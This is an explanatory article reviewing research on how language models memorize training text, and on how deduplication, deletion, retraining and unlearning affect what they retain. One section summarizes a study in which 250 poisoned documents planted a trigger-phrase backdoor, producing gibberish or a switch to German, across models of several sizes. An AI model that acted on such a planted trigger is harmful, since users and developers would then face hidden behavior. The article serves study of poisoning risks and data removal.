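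In the easiest version, the attacker has the whole biography except for one detail and asks which of ten candidates (15 for email addresses) fits the gap. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens chose correctly close to 100% of the time for biographies with just 16 copies. When the attacker had only the name, accuracy fell significantly. An attacker is unlikely to have nearly the entire record already, so the name-only result is more relevant to the woman with the newsletter. The easiest version still shows that the information is in the model even when a plain question doesn't bring it out.

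Results also varied by detail. The model produced email addresses with high accuracy in every format. It produced the random ID when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but continued with a generic sentence when the prompt contained only a name. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, the model picked the correct occupation from a list less than 50% of the time, a lower accuracy than for most other details. A model's failure to produce one detail in a test therefore doesn't show that it has lost the others.

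The standard models, which had never trained on biographies of these people, could often guess a person's nationality from the name, because the invented names follow real-world patterns. A model could therefore still make that guess if every copy of the person's biography were deleted from its training data, but it could not guess a randomly drawn email address this way.

Wei and colleagues also tested the model on details that the training text never states. They inserted chat logs in which each speaker had an assigned persona, such as someone who loves dancing and hates country music, and then asked the model to match usernames with personas. When given a username and ten personas to choose from, the model did about as well as chance. It did better when given a persona and asked for the username, choosing correctly at best 34% of the time, for chats inserted 64 times.

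### Sixteen paraphrases instead of sixteen copies

Developers remove exact duplicates, so it matters whether a model can learn a person's details from texts that each word them differently. Wei and colleagues trained two more models on 100 billion tokens, replacing the repeated biographies with paraphrases. A biography that would have been repeated 16 times now appeared in 16 different wordings, and a program checked that each contained every detail.

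When the biographies were paraphrased instead of copied exactly, the 8B model's accuracy in the easiest version of the attack dropped from 100% to 89%. But given only the person's name, it did better than the model trained on identical copies when biographies were inserted many times. The model seems to have learned facts about a person from the paraphrases, and to have learned identical copies more as a fixed text that it needs the right opening to recall. The 1B model trained on paraphrases couldn't generate the biographical details, though it could sometimes pick them out.

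By contrast, both models did no better than guessing on exam questions after training on paraphrased versions of the questions and answers. Even exact copies taught them something quite narrow. In one test set, made up of paired sentences that differ slightly and have opposite answers, models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences they had never seen.

It is unclear why paraphrases worked for biographies but not for exam questions. A biography attaches a few details to a name that appears nowhere else, and every paraphrase repeats both. An exam question may require several connected facts, and its answer is often just a letter. Whatever the reason, a company that deletes exact duplicates of a profile but keeps the rewritten versions could end up with a model that answers questions about the person more readily.

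### More text around the copies, and more text after them

The 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token models trained on the same inserted documents with the same number of copies, but the models with more web text memorized them less on nearly all the tests. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the collection. A password that appears once is therefore at greater risk of being memorized in a small collection than in a large one.

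Commercial models train on much more text. Llama 3, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models. That should further weaken the effect of a single newsletter. But commercial models are also usually larger, which has the opposite effect, and Hubble has too few model sizes to show which effect is stronger at that scale.

The order of the training data also affects what a model retains. Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models in which the insertions appeared only during part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained the passages. When they came in the last quarter, it retained more than the model with copies spread throughout. Even passages with 256 copies became steadily harder to detect once the copies stopped.

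Banaei and colleagues found that early and late insertions had almost equal final effects in OLMo 2. However, they inserted documents only in a late stage of training, whereas three quarters of the full training run followed the early insertions in Hubble.

Based on these results, Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text and placing it early in training. To place it early, a developer has to know which pages are sensitive, and a developer who knows that could leave them out instead. Early placement makes more sense for text such as copyrighted books, which the developer wants the model to learn from but not recite.

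### Why 250 poisoned documents were enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of documents to influence a larger model trained on more text. If the additional text diluted each document, the attacker would need more of them. They planted documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The behavior they chose was harmless, since the model only produced gibberish.

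Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. At every model size, the poisoning worked with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

Part of the explanation could be that model size and training data grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Hubble also found, and this could offset the dilution of poisoned documents in more clean text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training their 600-million and two-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so this offset can't be the full explanation, at least over that fourfold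 range.

The conflict is smaller when the results are compared at similar counts. Hubble's highest count, 256 copies, is almost the same as 250 documents. At that count, even the 1B model trained on 500 billion tokens had an AUC of 0.999 on the book excerpts, so close to the maximum of 1 that the test could hardly show any effect of dilution. The effect is easiest to see at lower counts, where a model has only partly learned a text.

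The measure of success probably misses some dilution as well. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if the phrase raised the output's perplexity, a measure of its randomness, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the final increases ranged from about 240 to about 500, according to charts from Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, so a backdoor could have weakened considerably and still counted as working. There's no sign that dilution had this effect, since the smallest model, which was trained on the smallest amount of clean text, had the weakest backdoor.

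The book excerpts and the backdoor also differ in what the model has to learn. To recite an excerpt, it must get a couple of hundred particular tokens right, all of them ordinary words that appear in other contexts in millions of other documents. The backdoor is one simple association with a phrase that almost never occurs elsewhere, so later training is unlikely to disturb it. This explanation fits the forgetting that Eichin and colleagues describe, but neither they nor Souly and colleagues tested it directly.

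Experiments on fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, suggest that the effect of adding clean text depends on the type of text and the number of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), unrelated clean examples made no difference to a planted behavior in two experiments, and other clean examples made it stronger. One model showed the behavior 70% of the time after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% of the time after training on 150,000 of each. With just 500 poisoned examples, however, adding clean ones weakened the behavior.

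Souly and colleagues got similar results with a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They added it to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, much as Hubble's 1B models forgot early insertions. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviors.

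Removing one of the 250 poisoned documents would have little effect on the backdoor, since 249 would remain. But the backdoor isn't broadly supported either, because removing 150 would leave 100, which was too few to produce it in any model tested. To get rid of it, a developer would need to find most of the poisoned documents, though not all, among the many millions in a typical collection.

### Unlearning some biographies and keeping their neighbors

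Hubble also offers an unusually well-controlled test of unlearning, because Wei and colleagues knew exactly which texts their model had trained on and how often. They took the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens and tried to make it unlearn half of the book excerpts and biographies that had been inserted 256 times, but keep the other half. They also tested the model on similar texts that had not been inserted.

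After unlearning, the model should perform like the standard model, which had never trained on the inserted texts, on the half to be unlearned, and as well as before on everything else. Wei and colleagues tried three published methods with many settings. Two, RMU and RR, disrupt the model's internal representation of the unwanted text. The third, SatImp, trains the model against that text while giving some tokens more weight.

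None of the three methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All three could make the model worse on the unwanted texts, but they also damaged its performance on the half it was supposed to keep and on texts it had never seen. The damage to unseen texts means that the methods removed some general skill at handling biographies or old books along with the memory of particular texts. Ghosal and colleagues had the same problem with memorized stories.

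The methods normally receive unrelated text to preserve, in this case Wikipedia articles. Wei and colleagues instead gave them the neighboring biographies and excerpts, the exact records each method was supposed to protect. The overall pattern stayed the same, and RMU and RR did worse. In practice, a company usually wouldn't have a list of such records, because it would have to know whose records resemble those of the person who asked.

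## Memorized passages deleted before training again

Retraining a model from scratch avoids the damage that the unlearning methods did to neighboring biographies in Hubble, but the new model may still be able to recite the deleted text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting every passage they had found a model reciting and then training the model again.

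Liu and colleagues trained four models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and, taking its most probable token at each step, checked whether it produced exactly the next 25. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these 50-token passages and the largest completed 175,813. They then deleted the passages wherever they occurred, including in the middle of other documents, and trained each model again from the start on what was left.

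The retrained models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages (48% for the smallest model). For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, that is roughly 60,000 passages.

The 40% is a share of the passages the first model could reproduce, not of the whole collection. Liu and colleagues tested only the openings of documents, where websites tend to put standard headings and notices, so their sample probably has more boilerplate than one from the middle of pages. The model trained after deletion did not reproduce the other 60%, though chance differences between training runs may account for some of those passages.

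In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the test passages, none of which it had trained on word for word. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the passages came from a different collection. A collection six times as large can also contain more near-duplicates, which were the main reason models could still complete deleted passages.

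### What stricter deletion costs

An exact match misses a copy with one comma out of place. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch of text that had at least 20, 10 or 5 tokens in a row in common with any of the listed passages. These are the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters, which had originally completed 151,598 passages:

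| What the filter deleted | Training tokens kept | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

Moving from exact matching to ten-token matching seems worthwhile, since it removed about 530 million more tokens and stopped the model from completing about 57,000 more passages. Moving from ten tokens to five removed almost ten billion more tokens but stopped the model from completing only about 2,300 more passages.

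Five tokens can be as little as "at the end of the", and 150,000 passages contain a huge number of everyday phrases that short. A five-token filter for a single club newsletter would delete much less text because it would have far fewer phrases to match. But even one page is likely to contain a few phrases that appear on millions of other pages.

### From near-duplicates to counting

To find out where the surviving completions came from, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random and searched the training text for stretches that differed from them by fewer than 20 tokens. They found near-duplicates of every completion they picked.

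After exact copies were deleted, the retrained model still reproduced a passage that introduces and quotes the Sixth Amendment, on the right to a speedy trial. Other pages introduce the quotation differently, and one leaves out the comma after "prosecutions". None of these pages matches all 50 tokens, so the exact filter left them in place. The model also reproduced a question about where the Ragsdale family comes from, taken from a surname website that uses the same wording for every family. To do this, it only had to copy the name from the prompt into a sentence it had already learned.

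Stricter filters removed most but not all of this. The clause of the U.S. Constitution that makes federal law supreme survived even the 20-token filter, probably because reprints differ in punctuation and capitalization often enough to break up the longer matches.

The passages the model still produced after the five-token filter were mostly predictable from the prompt alone: the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet, state abbreviations in order, a table of contents running from Part 1 to Part 9. One exception was a numbered list of American presidents with their years in office. Given Washington and the beginning of Adams's term, the model correctly continued to Jefferson and Madison, which it could not have worked out by counting. The order of the presidents is widely supported knowledge, and the model could still learn it from text that shared no five consecutive tokens with the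 deleted list.

Liu and colleagues checked this shift toward predictable text by testing whether the original GPT-2 XL could complete the surviving passages, whether a model trained on a separate part of the web collection could, and whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified them as continuations of a pattern. All three measures rose as the filters got stricter. When they repeated the experiment with 100-token passages, the surviving passages were similar in type and included standard wording from a medical advice site and citations from a study guide. They found no case of a model composing the missing text creatively.

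This makes word-for-word completion weaker evidence for a rights holder. A model that completes a distinctive passage exactly has almost certainly trained on something very close to it, but not necessarily on the copy at the rights holder's web address.

### A cheaper test for predictable text

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that avoids retraining and needs only the finished model and a sample of its training text. It splits a passage into an opening p and a continuation s, and computes

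$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model continues p with s. The denominator is the average probability of s after thousands of openings drawn at random from the training data. If s is likely after almost any opening, the ratio is low.

Their example is the opening "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.02 after this opening and 0.004 after an average one. The ratio is 5, so most of the probability comes from how common the name is. The woman's phone number might also have a probability of 0.02 after the opening of her club newsletter, but only 0.000001 after an average opening. That ratio is 20,000, so the phone number is clearly tied to that page or to something very similar.

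Tiwari and colleagues count a passage as memorized if it passes two thresholds. The continuation must be likely enough to be a practical risk, which they set at one chance in 100 for four-token names and one in 10,000 for 50-token passages. The ratio must also exceed the average ratio for text known to be easy to predict, which they calculated separately for each model.

They applied the test to Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters, using passages from the models' own training data. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that would count as memorized under an ordinary extraction test were common text. The share was highest for names of people, places and organizations. They also tested 1,000 passages that each occur exactly once in a well-known training collection, and about 40% of these were classified as common too. This supports the suspicion that when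 models such as Comma recite text that occurs only once in their training data, they are sometimes rebuilding it from common patterns.

The ratio is only a rough substitute for retraining. In a small check, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a model without each of 50 Wikipedia passages and found a correlation of 0.71 between the ratio and the passages' counterfactual memorization scores.

Counting sequences could also be mistaken for memorized text. "Part 5, Part 6" is almost certain after "Part 3, Part 4" but very unlikely after a random opening, so its ratio is high even though a model can predict it without memorizing it. Setting the threshold by easy text should exclude some of these cases, but others will still exceed an average threshold. The method also hasn't been adapted to chatbots, whose later training changes what counts as a typical opening.

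Repetition is a cruder sign of predictable text. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a test in which the model continued training documents for 500 tokens. The model reproduced tables, recipe lists and contents pages especially well. When at most 40% of a continuation's tokens were distinct, accurate recall often meant that the model had learned a template, which carries less copyright or privacy risk than reproducing a page of a novel.

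Tiwari and colleagues conclude that deleting or unlearning a passage will mostly fail if the model produces it because the text is common. In many such cases, nobody has much reason to request its removal. The harder cases are passages that are distinctive but exist in several slightly different versions.

### Ten copies with a few words changed

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much altered copies of a passage help a model memorize the original. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and inserted each one ten times into a different public-domain book. In some versions of the experiment, all ten copies were identical. In others, one was the original and the other nine had a fixed number of tokens replaced, usually at different positions in each copy.

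They trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the 100 books for a single pass. Then they ran a membership test to tell the original passages from 100 similar ones that they had never inserted:

| What the book contained | Mean AUC for the original passage |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
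| The original alone | 0.59 |

If the copies of a passage differ by four tokens each, removing exact duplicates leaves them all in place. The model then memorizes the passage almost as well as if it had trained on ten identical copies, so the developer does not move from the first row to the last as expected.

The AUC depends heavily on the training settings, so these values don't carry over to other models. The latest version of the study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), replaces the AUC with a measure of how many exact copies one altered copy is worth. In four models from different developers, a copy with 10% of its tokens changed was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens changed was worth 0.13 to 0.19. The altered copies had a similar effect on extraction, and real near-duplicates from the web followed the same downward trend as the artificial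 ones.

Suppose a collection has the original newsletter and nine versions that each differ from it by 10%. At 0.65 of an exact copy each, the nine versions count as 5.85 copies, or 6.85 with the original. By this rough estimate, deleting only the original would remove about 15% of the support for its wording.

Altered copies mattered only slightly more when they preserved the meaning of the passage. With ten tokens replaced, a copy was worth 0.65 of an exact copy if the new words fitted the context and 0.54 if they were random. Shilov and colleagues also had three chatbots paraphrase the passages, and each paraphrase was worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. GPT-4o's paraphrases helped most, but they also changed the wording least, keeping about 73% of the original tokens. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this type of memorization depends mainly on shared words, though they caution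 that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

### How a near-duplicate search works

A company that wants to delete every version of a page has to find them first. The standard tools come from deduplication, and they compare overlapping groups of words. Take this short news item:

*The city council voted on Tuesday to close the old swimming pool after engineers found three deep cracks in the concrete floor.*

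Its 22 words form 20 overlapping groups of three, such as "the city council", "city council voted" and "council voted on". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of groups they share divided by the number of distinct groups in both texts combined. It ranges from 0 when the texts share no groups to 1 when their sets of groups are identical.

Suppose there are four other versions of the item. A second newspaper prints it and adds "Staff report" at the end. A third newspaper changes "Tuesday" to "Monday". A blog paraphrases it: *Engineers discovered serious cracking in the concrete floor of the aging public pool, so the council decided this week to shut it.* The last version is a Spanish translation.

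| Version | Groups in common | Different groups in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syndicated copy | 20 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Light edit | 17 | 23 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 38 | 0.05 |
| Translation | 0 | About 40 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the search finds only the syndicated copy. It misses the light edit because one changed word breaks three groups, a large share in such a short text. In a 500-word article, the same change would leave a similarity of about 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would also catch the light edit here, but no sensible threshold would catch the paraphrase, whose only matches are "in the concrete" and "the concrete floor".

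Calculating the Jaccard similarity of every pair of pages is infeasible for a whole training collection, since a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs. MinHash, based on 1997 work by the computer scientist Andrei Broder, replaces each page with a short list of numbers. To get the first number, the software uses a formula to turn every word group into a random-looking number, then keeps only the smallest for each page. For any two pages, each distinct word group found in either page is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages have the same minimum exactly when both contain that group, so the chance of a match equals their Jaccard similarity.

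For the light edit, that chance is 17 in 23, or 74%. A single match or mismatch is weak evidence of how similar two texts are, so the software repeats the process with, say, 100 different formulas. On average, 74 of the 100 numbers will match the original's for the light edit, 91 for the syndicated copy and 5 for the paraphrase.

To avoid comparing every pair of lists, the software can cut each list into 20 blocks of five numbers and compare only pages whose lists match on at least one whole block. The light edit has a better than 99% chance of meeting this condition, and the paraphrase has less than one chance in 100,000.

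The method is weak at finding quotations. If a 500-word page quotes the entire news item, all 20 of the item's groups match, but the page has 498 groups, so the similarity is only 0.04, lower than for the paraphrase. A company looking for one particular text can instead measure the share of that text's groups that appear on the other page, which here would be 100%.

Deduplicating whole documents leaves many such overlaps behind. SlimPajama is a public collection of 627 billion tokens left after removing documents with a similarity above 0.8, based on groups of 13 instead of three. Removing them cut the text by almost half. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens that still occurred about 1,000 times each and searched part of the collection for altered versions. They estimate that each passage had around 4,000 additional near-duplicates within 14 token edits and more than 20,000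 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French towns, which follow one template and differ in little besides the name.

They chose those passages for being so heavily repeated, and they don't expect a typical passage to have many near-duplicates. Judging by the numbers, though, removing duplicates before training does not seem to guarantee that no other versions of a page remain.

### Paraphrases and translations

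Checking for word overlap can't find a translation, but that might not matter if a translation adds little to the model's memory of the original. Paraphrases added little in Shilov's experiment, which suggests that translations would too. However, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence against this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*.

Kazdan and colleagues machine-translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German, and calculated the direction in which training on each version would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the directions for a text and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts, and sometimes less similar, because language affected the direction more than content did. In more capable models, the directions for a text and its translation were consistently more similar than those for unrelated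 texts. The researchers argue that translations therefore act more and more like exact duplicates as models improve.

They measured only the direction of a single training step, not what a model retains by the end of training, and they didn't delete a text to see whether its translation could replace it. Shilov and colleagues measured memory for exact wording, in fairly small models. Both results can be right. A Spanish version of the pool story may do very little to help a model recite the English one, but could still teach it that the pool closed because of cracks. The paraphrased biographies that Wei and colleagues gave the larger Hubble model seem to have worked the same way.

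A company could search by meaning instead of wording. Kazdan and colleagues used a small model to convert about 190 million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their content, then measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbor in samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages. In the largest samples, the nearest neighbors were much closer than the trend in the smaller samples predicted. A larger training collection is more likely to contain another page with nearly the same content as the one on a deletion list.

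A search like this could find the blog's paraphrase of the pool story, but it would also find independent reports by journalists who attended the council meeting, and the first newspaper has no claim over those. Someone would have to read the results and decide which are versions of the article and which are separate accounts of the same event.

### What one web address leaves out

Suppose the woman with the newsletter sends the company the newsletter's web address, and the company deletes that page and retrains the model. The club may still have the same newsletter on an older website, and an archive may have saved a copy. Last year's issue may have the same contact box under different news. A member may have pasted the box into a long forum discussion, and a partner club abroad may have translated the whole issue.

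The company can find the first two with an exact or near-duplicate search. Last year's issue might fall below the similarity threshold, and the forum discussion almost certainly would, unless the company searches for the contact box separately. Any search based on wording would miss the translation. Most unlearning methods have the same gap, because they start from a list of texts to forget and are tested on those same texts. Shilov and colleagues argue that these methods should work on groups of related texts instead.

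But her phone number is the same in all of these versions, including the translation, so she would do better to give the company the number as well as the address. The company could then search the whole collection for the digits, allowing for spaces and country codes, and remove them from every page without deciding which pages count as copies of the newsletter.

A newspaper that wants an article removed would need to supply the full text, since one short string wouldn't be enough, and ask for the removal of near-duplicates and long quotations too. Its copyright claim probably doesn't extend to paraphrases that repeat only the facts, so a search by wording covers most of what it can demand.

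Neither type of search works well for a fact such as a person's birthplace. The fact can be worded in many ways, and the pages that mention it may have nothing else in common with the page on the list.

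## Every document mentioning a fact removed from the training data

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, looked for pages that give a fact, such as a birthplace, by searching for the people and places involved. They used entity linking, in which software recognizes names in a text and matches each to a database entry, so that "Alighieri" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the mention count is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing five collections, 2.1 terabytes of text in all, took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

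Kandpal and colleagues checked how many of these documents were relevant by reading one randomly chosen document for each of 300 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. About 60% of the documents the method counts are therefore relevant.

Even this rough count predicted which questions a model could answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with a count around 10 and more than 55% of those with a count around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Smaller models showed the same trend at lower accuracy.

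The counts were also very similar across collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A developer who swaps one large web collection for another will probably get a model that knows mostly the same facts.

### Are rare facts just harder questions?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do badly on rare facts because questions about obscure subjects are harder or less clear. They used Natural Questions, where five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and scored each person's answers against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. The researchers suggest this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to ask for simple facts and the Wikipedia pages are shorter.

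These people were reading the answers rather than recalling them, so the result shows that the questions make sense and the answers aren't hard to find, not that obscure facts are easy to remember. GPT-Neo models did best on the rare facts too when they were given the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. This is better evidence than the human scores, because the same models had failed on those questions when they answered from memory.

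### Training again without the documents

To find out whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 collection of web pages. They sorted TriviaQA questions by mention count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and picked 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document in C4 that mentioned both parts of any of these facts. The deletions covered only several hundred questions but removed about 30% of the collection. They trained a second model on what was left, and both training runs made a single pass through the data.

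The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that had few, because even the first model had barely learned those facts.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. But shorter training could lower accuracy on those questions too, so this doesn't fully separate its effect from that of the deletions. A comparison with equally well-supported facts whose documents stayed in would have been more convincing. Still, a slight overall decline probably doesn't explain why accuracy dropped sharply on the well-supported facts and hardly at all on the rare ones.

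Rare facts depend most on single documents, but a model can only lose a fact that it has learned. If the model had learned the woman's phone number, removing the club newsletter from the training data would remove that knowledge, but the model probably never learned it.

For a fact with 10,000 relevant documents, the experiment removed all 10,000. The result shows that the full set matters, but the experiment did not test the effect of removing just one document.

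### What partial removal might cost

BLOOM's curve gives a rough idea of what would happen if a company deleted only some of the documents. If accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in the mention count, then removing k documents out of n changes it by

$$10 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right) \text{ points}$$

| Documents at the start | Documents removed | Change in accuracy |
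|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | -0.0004 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | -3 points |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | -10 points |
| 10,000 | 9,990 | -30 points |
| 10 | 1 | -0.46 points |
| 10 | 5 | -3 points |

On a curve like this, the effect of removing documents depends only on the share removed. Removing half of 10 documents has the same effect as removing half of 10,000, and a 30-point fall requires removing 99.9% of the documents.

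These figures are averages over many facts, because a model gets any particular question either right or wrong. A loss of 0.46 points means that if 1,000 facts had ten documents each, removing one document per fact would make the model lose about five of the facts.

The curve supports this calculation only loosely, because it compares different facts, not the same fact before and after a deletion. Suppose a company deletes all but ten of the pages that mention both Dante and Florence. Thousands of other pages still discuss Dante, so the model may do much better on him than on a poet who only ever appeared on ten pages. A model may also learn more from one clear biography than from 50 pages that mention a person and a city in passing. The formula is undefined when no documents remain, because zero has no logarithm.

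The estimate for one document in 10,000 is still fairly safe. Even if the true slope were ten times as steep, removing that document would cause a drop of only 0.004 points.

### Facts that survive the removal

Later experiments suggest that removing every document that mentions both parts of a fact often leaves much of the knowledge in place. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters. They picked facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first got right at a certain point early in training. They then returned to an earlier saved copy of the model, replaced every document in the next batch of data that mentioned both parts of one of these facts, and repeated that stretch of training.

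The models got fewer of these facts right than before, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what they would score by always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either part (17% to 44% of the batch), the models didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

They also tried this with exam questions, many of which don't involve a pair of names, by replacing the documents that a keyword search ranked highest. Accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points, but again stayed well above the baseline.

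The main limitation is that Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one batch. The models had already trained on earlier data, which could have contained the same facts and brought the models close to the right answers.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two parts appear together at least ten times in that text. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both parts. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was a very common name, such as "France". After retraining, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

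This small net change is the difference between larger losses and gains. The original model got about 660 of the facts right. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong, but it got about 160 others right that the original had gotten wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the multiple-choice format. For example, a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw may stop picking Warsaw as the capital of other countries and correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

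The model still answered correctly on about 400 facts after the filter removed nearly every sentence that connected their parts. The filter may have missed some sentences that used an unusual name. Some correct answers may also have come from general patterns, as when Hubble's standard models predicted nationalities from names.

Kandpal's model seems to have lost much more. One likely reason is that it had to produce the answer itself, while Sindlinger's chose from a list averaging about 32 candidates, so a vague association could be enough to pick the right one. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted whole documents, including the surrounding text about the same person or place, while Sindlinger and colleagues deleted only single sentences.

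### Pages that help without stating the fact

If a model can still answer a question after training without any page that states the answer, other pages must have contributed. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the pages that contribute to an answer. It trained models on facts they didn't already know, so that the source of each fact was certain. BM25, a standard keyword search that looks only at the words in a document, found the sources better than methods that estimate influence from the model itself.

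The documents that state a fact may not be the ones that most influence whether a model produces it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, researchers retrained a model after removing every document marked as stating one of 50 facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 points. Removing the documents BM25 selected, which included 76% of the marked documents along with others, lowered accuracy by 15 points. Removing the documents selected by three influence-based methods lowered it further. Some of the documents these methods ranked highest taught the model what kind of answer a question calls for, rather than the answer to a particular question.

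In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found the same mismatch in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. They searched for training passages relevant to about 5,400 facts, using BM25 and their new influence method, TrackStar. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and checked how much more likely the right answer became. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the answer.

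Many of the passages TrackStar selected supported the answer only indirectly. For example, one test prompt was about which country Carleton College is in, and a page about a different American college could make "USA" more likely without mentioning Carleton. In larger models and models trained on more text, the influential passages more often stated the fact. Pages that only help a model guess the answer may therefore matter less in today's largest models than in these experiments.

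Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest for each fact. Two thirds mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both parts. These figures partly reflect the method's bias toward very short sentences. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

A company that wants to remove someone's birthplace from a model could delete every training page that states it, and the model might still predict it correctly. To prevent this, the company might have to delete a large share of the pages about the person or the city, as in Nadkarni's more drastic experiment.

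### How facts build up and fade

Kandpal's curve compares finished models, so it doesn't show how repeated mentions turn into a correct answer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data while continuing to train OLMo models. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either as exact copies or in a new wording each time.

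After every exposure, the model gave the right answer a higher probability, and then the gain began to fade. The gain was largest when the test repeated a sentence from the passage, smaller when it reworded the sentence, and smallest when it combined several sentences. Exact copies produced bigger immediate gains than paraphrases, but their gains faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the two had similar effects.

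In a seven-billion-parameter model partway through training, each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure erased about 25% of the peak gain on exact sentences when the model had trained on identical copies, and about 21% when it had trained on paraphrases. The loss is therefore fastest soon after an exposure and slows over time.

Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that this explains why models learn rare facts so poorly. If a fact comes up often, each mention adds to what remains of the gain from the last one, until the answer becomes likely enough for the model to produce it. If the mentions are too far apart, each gain fades completely before the next mention, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. They call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold.

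They estimated this threshold by extending the fading trend, and the real one may differ between types of fact. Other experiments give mixed evidence. Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a single insertion by the end of training, which fits the idea of a threshold, but Banaei and colleagues still found a small average effect in OLMo 2.

Larger models gained more from each exposure to a fact, but models that had already trained for longer did not. Training on more text seems to help mainly because more facts appear often enough for the model to learn them, rather than because the model learns faster.

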